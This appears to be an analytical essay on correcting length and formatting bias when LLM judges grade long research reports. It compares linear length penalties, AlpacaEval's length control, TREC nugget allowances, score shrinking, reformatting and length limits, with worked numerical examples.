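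The researchers gave a random third of the tasks, 284 standardised and 122 real-world, to two models under three prompts. They asked for a concise but complete interpretation in the first, just an interpretation in the second, and a detailed interpretation in the third. From the concise to the detailed prompt, median answer length rose from about 505 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 825 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. For each model and kind of task, they then fitted a straight line to the three pairs of average length and average score. The table gives the slopes in points per 1,000 characters, with 95% intervals.

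| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised scenarios | 7.9 (5.6–10.4) | 4.2 (2.4–6.0) |
| Real-world scenarios | 5.2 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (3.3–8.3) |

Zhao and colleagues used the average of the four slopes, 5.75 points per 1,000 characters, to adjust the scores of all ten models in the study. On the standardised scenarios, that average doesn't fit Qwen or DeepSeek well. An extra 1,000 characters raised Qwen's score by 4.2 points, but the adjustment would subtract 5.75. The same increase in length raised DeepSeek's score by 7.9 points, so it would still come out 2.1 points ahead after the adjustment. The other eight models may have different slopes, so Zhao and colleagues call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length.

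The intervals are also wide, each extending at least 30% above and below its estimate. If OpenAI's coefficient were equally uncertain, the reversal between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily disappear.

In this benchmark the adjustment changed little. The ranking on real-world scenarios stayed the same. On standardised scenarios the rank correlation between the original and adjusted orders was 0.93. The most visible change there was in second place, where Kimi-K3 (44.2 points before, 45.6 after) overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (45.3 before, 40.7 after).

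### The objection that useful text pays the same price

Like a length penalty in training, the formula deducts as much for useful text as for padding. At OpenAI's rate, the earlier example's extra 400 words, or about 2,400 characters, lose the report 7.1 points. The net loss is 5.1 points if the words are padding that earns an expected 2 points, and still 2.1 points if they meet another 5-point criterion.

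At a penalty of 0.0000294 per character, meeting a 5-point criterion raises the score only if it takes fewer than 0.05 / 0.0000294 ≈ 1,700 characters, or roughly 280 words. A simple fact fits easily within that limit, but a careful explanation of why two studies disagree might not.

The way researchers estimate the coefficient makes the problem worse. A model prompted for detail adds facts as well as padding, so subtracting the slope also removes the reward for better coverage. Zhao and colleagues say their own slope reflects the prompt's effect on content as well as length.

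An extreme case comes from HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, where the adjustment uses a steeper coefficient of 0.0000784. A medical model trained on separate verdicts for each criterion scored 56.19 there before adjustment and 3.82 after. The same model trained on one overall rating per answer scored 50.50 before and 31.94 after. The formula implies that answers averaged about 8,700 characters with the first training method and 4,400 with the second. Many people asking a health question would prefer the shorter answers, but it is hard to believe that the longer ones were worth almost nothing when they met more of the criteria.

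Defenders of the adjustment can reply, as with reports matched for length, that readers have limited time. On this view, the adjusted score measures how much an answer achieves for its length, so the formula should lower the score for added text even when that text is useful.

This is a good defence for chat answers, but it is weaker for a research report that readers will search for particular facts, because the sections they don't read take up little of their time. Publishing both scores would let readers use the unadjusted score to judge coverage and the adjusted one to judge coverage at a given length.

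Another reply is to keep the formula but estimate the coefficient from padding alone. Wang and colleagues' padding experiment allows a rough estimate. Under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, irrelevant text raised scores by about a third as much as the length slope predicts, so the coefficient would be about a third of that slope. Given the experiment's limits, this only suggests that the usual coefficient may be much too large for removing inflation.

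### Predicting the result at equal length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024, takes a different approach. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to short instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its original result was a win rate, which models could raise by writing more. The length-controlled version fits a formula to the judge's choices:

probability that the judge prefers the model = σ(a + b × tanh(Δ / k) + d)

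σ is the same function as in Chatbot Arena's style control, which later applied a similar idea to people's votes. The term a is the general difference between the model and the baseline, and d accounts for instructions that suit one of them better. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is, k is the typical size of that difference, and b is the strength of the length effect. After fitting the formula, the benchmark sets Δ to 0 to calculate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

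Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and d is 0. When the model's answers are longer by the typical amount, so that Δ = k, it wins σ(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.76) = 62% of comparisons. At equal length it would win σ(0.1) = 52%, so most of its apparent lead came from length.

The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. In the same example, going from Δ = 2k to Δ = 4k raises the predicted win rate only from 64.2% to 64.6%. This is more realistic than a straight line, because a judge probably doesn't see a tenth page as adding as much as a second one. It also limits how much a single enormous answer can affect the result.

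But the formula relies on a guess about how a model would do at a length it may never use. If every answer from a model is twice as long as the baseline's, there are no data on how well the model writes short ones. Like style control and the linear penalty, the formula can also remove credit that a longer answer deserved.

For rubric scores, the closest equivalent is Wang and colleagues' regression on the logarithm of length, which needs no baseline report.

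### An allowance for each fact found

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, faced the same problem in 2003. Systems in its question-answering track had to report everything worth knowing about a person, organisation or thing, and could have covered more facts by returning more text. TREC therefore let the permitted length grow with the number of relevant facts.

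Human assessors listed the facts for each question, called nuggets, and marked each one as vital or merely acceptable. They then checked which nuggets an answer contained and calculated:

- recall = vital nuggets found / all vital nuggets
- allowance = 100 characters × (vital + acceptable nuggets found)
- precision = 1 if the answer is within the allowance, otherwise allowance / length
- score = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

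β sets how much more recall counts than precision. TREC first set it to 5 and later to 3. Acceptable nuggets don't raise recall, but they increase the allowed length enough to cover their own text.

Suppose a question has five vital nuggets, and a 1,000-character answer contains four of them plus two acceptable nuggets. The table compares this answer with two versions that are each 400 characters longer, using β = 3.

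| Version | Length | Allowance | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| With padding | 1,400 | 600 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| With the fifth vital nugget | 1,400 | 700 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The two additions are equally long, but under TREC's method the padding lowers the score by 4 points and the missing fact raises it by 14. OpenAI's formula would deduct the same 1.2 points for either. TREC's method is the best answer to the objection above because it accounts for the value of the added text.

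This correction still relies on the grader to recognise which facts are in the report. When a lenient judge gives credit wrongly, both recall and the allowance rise, which weakens the penalty when it is most needed. In the running example, the 1,000-word report meets 12 of 20 criteria. With an allowance of 83 words per criterion met, it is almost exactly at its limit and scores 62.5. Adding 400 words of padding lowers the score to 61.0 under a strict judge. Under a lenient judge who credits an extra 0.4 criteria on average, as in the first section, the padded version scores about 63.0, which is higher than the original despite the penalty.

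The allowance would also need rescaling for reports. TREC allows 100 characters per listed fact, not counting spaces. A 5,000-word report has around 25,000 characters by that count, so it would have to contain 250 listed facts to avoid a penalty, and a rubric with 26 criteria lists too few. A developer could set the allowance at 200 words per criterion, but naming a law takes one sentence, while comparing ten countries takes several pages. Giving each criterion its own allowance would be fairer, and the rubric's author could write it next to the point value.

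### Does the choice of reference length matter?

OpenAI always uses a reference length of 2,000 characters. Zhao and colleagues instead set one for each kind of task, using the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for standardised scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. An answer of typical length for its kind of task therefore keeps roughly its original score.

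In a purely linear formula, changing the reference length moves every score on the same kind of task by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how models rank within that kind. With a reference of 2,000 instead of 1,151, every adjusted score on the standardised scenarios would rise by 849 × 0.0000575 = 0.049, or 4.9 points. Scores on the real-world scenarios would rise by only 1.6 points, so the standardised scenarios would look 3.3 points easier relative to the real-world ones.

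This benchmark's formula isn't purely linear, however, because an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero without adjustment, and no other answer can fall below zero. Raising the reference to 2,000 would lift a model that makes no such errors by 4.9 points, but would lift one that makes them on a tenth of the tasks by only about 4.4. That half-point difference could change the order of two close models, even though neither model's answers had changed.

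A median also depends on which models are in the study. If five new models with very long answers joined the benchmark, the median would rise and so would every older model's adjusted score. A fixed reference avoids this and is better for a public ranking, but someone has to justify the chosen length.

A high reference length can reward answers that have no content. With OpenAI's formula, a blank answer that earns no rubric points gets 2,000 × 0.0000294 = 0.059, or 5.9 points, just for being short. Few systems return blank answers, but a brief refusal gets nearly the same bonus. A simple fix would be to adjust only answers longer than the reference, though a shorter answer would then have no advantage over one of exactly 2,000 characters.

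Character counts aren't comparable across languages either. Zhao and colleagues ran their benchmark in Chinese, in which one character often carries as much meaning as several English letters, so their coefficient, though nearly twice OpenAI's, doesn't show that their judge rewarded length more strongly.

### From chat answers to 5,000-word reports

A 5,000-word English report has about 30,000 characters. OpenAI's formula would deduct 28,000 × 0.0000294 = 0.82, or 82 points, so a report that met every criterion would score 18 out of 100.

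Moving the reference length to 30,000 characters doesn't solve the problem. A typical report would keep its score, but a blank page would gain 88 points and score higher than a report that deserved 60. The coefficient is wrong for texts of this length because it assumes that the thirtieth thousand characters add as many points as the third thousand.

Wang and colleagues found a slope of 9.2 points per log unit of length in long reports under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This slope shows how much the shape of the curve matters. The table compares the two predictions of how many points go with 400 extra words.

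| Change in length | OpenAI's linear coefficient | Wang and colleagues' logarithmic slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,400 words | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 to 5,400 words | 7.1 | 0.7 |

The linear prediction is ten times as large for the longer report. The logarithmic slope isn't ready for general use either, because it comes from financial research reports and differed between the two judges. Even among short medical answers, the coefficient for HealthBench Hard is 2.7 times the one for HealthBench Professional. Each benchmark therefore needs its own coefficient, and a new one whenever it changes its judge.

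A length adjustment should also leave out web addresses, which nobody reads as prose. Liu and colleagues left them out when they matched reports by length. Gemini's reports in Sharma and colleagues' study averaged 111 citations. If each citation included a 60-character web address, the addresses would add 6,660 characters and lower the adjusted score by nearly 20 points under OpenAI's formula, so a system could raise its score by deleting its sources.

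To find the coefficient, a developer could ask several research agents to write reports of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 words on each request, then have the benchmark's usual judge grade them all. If scores rise by about as much from 2,500 to 5,000 words as from 5,000 to 10,000, a logarithmic formula fits. If they stop rising after 5,000, the formula should level off there. The developer would also need padded versions of some of the 2,500-word reports to see how much of the rise comes from length alone. Since an agent may do more research when it has to write 10,000 words, each agent should use the same collected sources for all three lengths.

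### Shrinking scores to limit the effect of formatting

Formatting is harder to correct with a formula, because no single count describes it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* measures how far a judge's scores move when only the formatting changes, then limits how much any such change can affect the final scores. The method has three steps:

1. Have a language model reformat or lightly rephrase answers without changing their substance, and grade them again. The typical change in score (the root mean square) is the judge's sensitivity, S.
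2. Move every score x towards a central value m by replacing it with αx + (1 − α)m, where α is between 0 and 1.
3. Add a small amount of random noise to each score.

The result comes with a guarantee. If a random change of the measured kind affects one answer, the probability that the scores move by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ. For this to hold, α has to be small enough that

τ > α × S × √(2/δ)

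The paper's main setting is τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, which makes the square root about 14. If reformatting typically moves a score by 0.5, α must be below 0.07. Two answers that were 4 points apart would then be less than 0.3 apart. The protection comes from this shrinking, because the theorem limits how large the noise can be but doesn't require any noise.

The experiments used four judges on 500 difficult chatbot questions. For one judge, QwQ-32B, the paper reports two different correlations between the original scores and those corrected for formatting, 81% in the text and 88% in the chart caption. Both fall within the abstract's range of 61–99% for all judges and settings, so the abstract can't be used to tell which is right. The paper also gives two values for the tolerance, 0.05 in the list of settings and 0.5 in the charts and abstract. A tolerance of 0.05 would require ten times as much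 shrinking as 0.5.

Neither figure shows that the corrected ranking is fairer. Shrinking all scores towards the same centre keeps them in the same order, and without noise their correlation with the original scores would be 100%. Suppose a report in prose gets 60, the same report with headings gets 65, and the centre is 60. With α = 0.2, the scores become 60 and 61. The formatted version still ranks higher, and the gap between reports that deserved 60 and 80 also shrinks from 20 points to 4.

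The method is therefore more useful for showing which score differences are too small to trust than for correcting them. A benchmark could give readers much the same information by publishing the unadjusted scores with the judge's sensitivity. If reformatting typically changes a report's score by 5 points, readers should be wary of a 3-point difference between two reports.

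## Does reformatting a report or limiting its length before grading help?

Reformatting can hide which system wrote a report, but the few direct tests don't show that it makes grading more accurate. A language model that does the reformatting often changes how certain the claims sound. A length limit stops a writer from adding text indefinitely to gain points, but a tight limit also removes content that earns points. In the best-documented case, a medical system gained about 1 point from shorter answers, although they probably met fewer of the rubric's criteria.

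### Five ways to make reports look alike

The examples below use the report on the solar subsidy.

| Step | Before | After | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the markdown | **Do not extend the scheme** until the price data arrive. | Do not extend the scheme until the price data arrive. | Emphasis, and the rows and columns of tables |
| Impose a template | Electricity prices rose in the same region, so treat the 12% estimate with care. | Finding: 12%. Limits: electricity prices also rose. | The order of the argument |
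| Rewrite in one style | Twelve per cent sounds impressive until you look at electricity prices. | The 12% estimate may partly reflect electricity prices. | How serious the writer thinks the problem is |
| Neutralise the tone | The subsidy probably raised installations by 12%. | The subsidy raised installations by 12%. | A justified hedge |
| Extract the claims | Installations rose by 12%, but so did electricity prices, so the subsidy may not be the cause. | Installations rose by 12%. Electricity prices rose by 12%. | The reasoning that connects the claims |

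Stripping markdown is the safest of these because it doesn't need a language model. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a program that replaces each link with its text and removes bold formatting, but keeps asterisks that mean multiplication. The researchers used it only to count characters. Two newer models wrote structured answers with bullets, bold labels and a closing summary in about 63% of trials, so a raw count made their answers seem fuller than those of older models.

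Tables need more care, because a program that only deletes the lines can turn a comparison of warranties into "Supplier A 2 years £400 Supplier B 1 year £350", with the values far from their column headings. Repeating the heading in each cell ("warranty: 2 years") keeps the meaning.

The cleaning rules should also be the same for every report. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applied one set of rules to both human-written abstracts and AI rewrites. A separate step removed chatty openings such as "Here is a rewritten version:" from the AI texts.

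Putting a report into a template can leave some fields empty. *SGHA* (2026) sorts research proposals from different systems into fields such as problem statement, evaluation plan and risks before an LLM judge sees them. If a system didn't produce a field, it is left as "not provided" rather than filled with invented content. But a judge may treat "not provided" as a fault even when the reader didn't need that part.

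One format also rarely suits every task. Cruz and Rey-Blanco had their medical system, MDIA, use a two-section format when a request gave little detail. Its score rose by 22.3 points on surgery questions and fell by 22.0 on rheumatology questions. Both figures are rough because they come from only 17 and 8 questions, but the score on all 525 questions also fell, by 2.5 or 2.7 points depending on the judge. The format changed the answers' content as well as their appearance, so applying a template to finished text might do less harm.

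### What do direct tests show?

A direct test would be to grade the same reports before and after reformatting, then compare both sets of scores with experts' verdicts. Such tests are hard to find for long reports. Soumik recommended removing formatting before grading but didn't test it.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested a form of reformatting on students' answers to maths problems rather than on reports. The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had marked wrongly by at least 2 points and rewrote them in a standard format that kept the student's logic. The judge was still wrong by at least 2 points on 64 of them (88.9%), and it marked only two (2.8%) exactly right.

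Even this small improvement may not come from the rewriting. The sample contained only answers the judge had got badly wrong, so regrading them unchanged would probably have corrected a few by chance. The researchers conclude that the judge struggled with the students' reasoning, not their presentation. That is convincing for these answers, which were chosen because they were hard to grade, but the test doesn't show how rewriting affects the grade of a report whose only advantage is an attractive layout.

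Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, wanted experts to compare research ideas from people and from an AI system without being swayed by the writing. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then put them into one style before the experts graded them. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

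So the rewriting hid the source well. But the study compared human ideas with AI ideas, not original versions with rewritten ones, so it doesn't show whether rewriting made the scores more accurate. The first author also read every human proposal to make sure the rewrite had kept its content, which is feasible for 49 short proposals but not for the 980 long reports in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

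### Rewriting adds errors of its own

It is hard to get a language model to change only the style of a text. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers to which GPT-4 had added headings, bold text and emojis, and warns that such rewrites can also rephrase or expand the original. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewrote personal stories. The study's measures of style shifted by an average of 1.16 standard deviations when the prompt asked only for a rewrite, and by 0.76 when it asked the model to keep the author's voice. Even with that second prompt, a measure of varied vocabulary rose by 35%. If a judge prefers rarer words, as Xian and colleagues' results suggest some do, that change alone could affect a score.

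Changes in certainty are more serious, because they alter what the report claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. A separate model compared each paraphrase with its source and judged which sounded more certain. On average, 50.6% of the paraphrases differed from the source in certainty, and 26.7% sounded more certain. In one example, a model turned a possible explanation for a chest X-ray finding into a definite one.

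When the researchers then told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of altered sentences fell only to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed the overall tilt towards certainty.

The models changed the certainty of claims less often in whole documents than in single sentences, but a larger share of the changes were increases. In 500 academic abstracts, they altered the certainty of 15–25% of claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 21.0% of claims sound more certain. At that rate, about ten findings in a report of 50 would sound more certain than the writer intended. These figures are preliminary, because the researchers hadn't properly checked the method for whole documents against human judgments. People also agree only weakly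 about certainty, even for single sentences.

Rewriting every report with the same model would still be unfair. Four of the five models made 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences more certain, so a cautious report would change more than an assertive one. Rewriting might remove judges' penalty for hedging, but it would also remove justified hedges.

Instructions to neutralise tone can also contradict themselves. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their model to write with less caution and qualification, but not to alter the strength or scope of any scientific claim. Removing a word like "probably" often makes a claim stronger, so a model can't always follow both instructions.

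*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes leaving the text unchanged and giving the judge a note about its style. A small trained model might label a research idea as wordy, estimate how far it is from a neutral presentation, and tell the judge not to reward the elaboration. The text keeps its tables and hedges, but the small model might mislabel a useful caveat as elaboration, and the judge would then ignore it.

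### Grading facts instead of the whole report

Grading individual facts is the most drastic way to keep presentation from affecting a report's grade. TREC now grades reports this way, using lists of facts like the nuggets described earlier.

The method can also identify padding. In the pilot task described in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), when a sentence contained no listed fact, the assessor labeled it as containing a crucial fact missing from the list, an on-topic but unnecessary fact, an irrelevant fact, or no new fact. The labels for unnecessary facts and no new fact would apply to on-topic padding and repetition. The earlier example of padding, an empty sentence about a company's position relative to its peers, would probably get one of these two labels.

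*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger evaluation, in which systems wrote reports from news articles in several languages. Assessors checked 24,399 sentences and found a listed fact in 9,485 (39%). Not all of the other 61% were padding, since a sentence can connect two facts or report something useful that the list omits.

Checking facts one at a time doesn't make an automatic grader strict. The run (one system's full set of reports) that people scored highest overall covered 22.7% of the listed facts according to people, but 49.8% according to the automatic grader. Part of the gap comes from citations, because a fact counted only if its source supported the sentence, and people judged that more strictly. Human and automatic grading also ranked the runs differently, with a Kendall's τ of 0.55 for coverage.

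A stricter rule about partial matches would help, because they made up 36% of the wrongful credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) give credit only when an answer fully supports a vital fact. One vital fact in their example is that international events such as the Olympics and the World Cup foster national pride, and an answer that supports only part of it gets no credit.

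A grader can't tell from a list of facts whether the report's argument makes sense or whether a reader could follow it. To judge those qualities, a grader needs to apply a few criteria to the original report, with its tables and headings in place.

### What happens when everyone has the same limit?

Summary evaluations have used length limits for decades. The Document Understanding Conferences, which ran from 2001 to 2007, capped summaries at 250 words in their last three years. The TREC track that Upadhyay and colleagues describe allows 400 words.

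RAGTIME is more informative because it set two length limits for each of its 61 requests, 2,000 and 10,000 characters. The organisers cut off any text beyond the limit before grading. They say most runs exceeded the limit, but the average length was above it for only four of 13 teams on the short reports and two on the long ones. Many runs must therefore have exceeded it on only some requests. One team's "short" reports averaged 10,761 characters, so the cut removed more than four-fifths of their text.

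A higher limit let systems cover more. One team's two runs covered an average of 44% of the listed facts with short reports (1,735 characters on average) and 57% with long ones (6,311 characters). That is about 10 points per log unit of length, close to the slope of 9.2 that Wang and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge. The automatic grader produced both percentages, so some of the gain could be credit given in error.

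Lawrie and colleagues suggest that longer reports contain more unsupported statements, but the results for individual runs are mixed. When the length limit went up, the share of supported sentences rose from 66.0% to 80.5% in the run with the best long reports but fell from 57.7% to 49.9% in another team's run.

The choice of limit affected the rankings. Kendall's τ between the short and long rankings was 0.60, so about a fifth of the pairs of runs changed order. Lawrie and colleagues think noise in the automatic grader could explain this, but one run shows that the limit itself matters. The organisers' own system wrote reports averaging 1,319 characters under both limits and got an overall automatic score of 0.562 each time. It ranked second among the short reports but 29th among the long ones, because its rivals had used the extra space.

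Another option, recommended by *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to cut the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. For a 1,000-word report and its 1,400-word rival, this would remove the last 200 words of the longer one. For reports as different in length as Gemini's and Perplexity's in Sharma and colleagues' study, it would remove the last 71% of the longer report, including any conclusion. The result would then depend heavily on where each writer had put the main findings.

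### MDIA: shorter answers, a higher score and less content

Writers can also adapt to a benchmark that penalises length, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco did in May 2026. Their system answers medical questions in several stages, and they told the stages that write and check the final answer to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters, cutting filler but keeping drug doses, thresholds and warning signs. The table shows the results on HealthBench Professional. The two rows marked "calculated" apply the benchmark's length penalty, described earlier, to the average length.

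| | Before the length target | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Score from GPT-5.4 | 61.66 | 62.72 |
| Length penalty (calculated) | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Score without the penalty (calculated) | 68.7 | 65.0 |
| Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.71 | 65.85 |

The smaller penalty was worth 4.7 points, but the score from GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.06. The shorter answers therefore seem to have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself. This is an estimate, because scores on the benchmark can't fall below zero, so some answers don't lose the full penalty.

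With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell by 1.86 points. If that score also includes the length penalty, the rubric score fell by about 6.5 points. A footnote in the paper reports a rise in the Gemini score, but the paper's tables and its discussion of the experiment show a fall, so the footnote probably swaps the two versions. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the changes of 1.06 and 1.86 could both be due to chance.

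Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the limit removed no important content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell slightly, from 83 to 80. But that count includes only complete failures, so it would not include an answer that dropped from 80 points to 70 because it left out a dose.

They chose the target after comparing their system's answers by length. Answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47 points, while those of 2,000–3,000 characters averaged 68 and those of 4,000–5,000 averaged 71. If these are scores before the penalty, it would lower the score to about 66.5 for an answer of 2,500 characters and about 63.6 for one of 4,500. The target would then suit the benchmark's scoring, even though the longer answers met more of the rubric.

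Answers under 2,000 characters scored low, but brevity may not have been the cause. Cruz and Rey-Blanco think short answers left out key facts, but a system may also write little when it doesn't have the answer. Cutting a good answer from 2,500 to 1,900 characters wouldn't necessarily lower its score by 20 points.

### How writers get around a limit

A writer can fit more points into the same space by dropping everything that helps the reader, as in "Subsidy: +12% installs (2-region comp.; elec. price confound)." A grader with a rubric could credit the finding, the method and its main weakness, but an official who doesn't know the abbreviations would learn very little. A word limit therefore also needs a criterion for clarity, preferably graded by someone who doesn't already know the answer.

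Tight limits encourage this. The example request in Upadhyay and colleagues' track, about the effects of sport on society, has nine subtopics, so a 400-word answer has room for only about 44 words on each.

Writers can also move text to places the limit doesn't cover. Cruz and Rey-Blanco want benchmarks to exempt references, appendices and supplementary material from the length penalty when these make an answer easier to check. That makes sense for references, but a writer could put five pages of analysis in an exempt appendix and earn points for it. Giving no points for text that doesn't count towards the limit would prevent this. Words in tables should count towards the limit too, but not the symbols that draw the table.

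A single length limit also disadvantages reports that answer broad requests. RAGTIME's requests had 16 listed facts on average, so a 2,000-character report had about 125 characters, or 20 words, per fact. The same limit would allow 40 words per fact for a request with eight facts and ten for a request with 32.

### Starting from the reader's need

RAGTIME's requests describe who will read the report, such as an archaeologist planning an expedition to Machu Picchu. Eleven requests appeared twice, with the same question but different readers. The same two length limits applied to the reports for both readers, although one might need a short briefing and the other a detailed account of the evidence.

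A better limit would depend on what the reader has to do. Suppose an official has ten minutes to decide whether to extend the solar subsidy. At 240 words a minute, they can read 2,400 words. If they need a 300-word recommendation and answers to five questions at about 300 words each, the target is 1,800 words, and 2,400 can be the hard limit. An analyst who has to check the 12% estimate also needs the data and methods, so a report answering the same request might need 6,000 words.

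The person setting the limit can test it before grading with it. They could have an expert write the report at 900, 1,800 and 3,600 words, give each version to different readers, and count how many of the five questions those readers answer correctly in ten minutes. If readers do as well with 1,800 words as with 3,600, the shorter limit is enough. If they do badly with all three, the request probably covers too much and should have fewer questions.

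When a report is too long, the grader can return it to the system with the word count and ask for a shorter version. Cutting off the end is quicker, but it may remove the recommendation and leave the background. If the system shortens the report itself, it has to decide what the reader can do without, which is part of the skill a report benchmark should measure.
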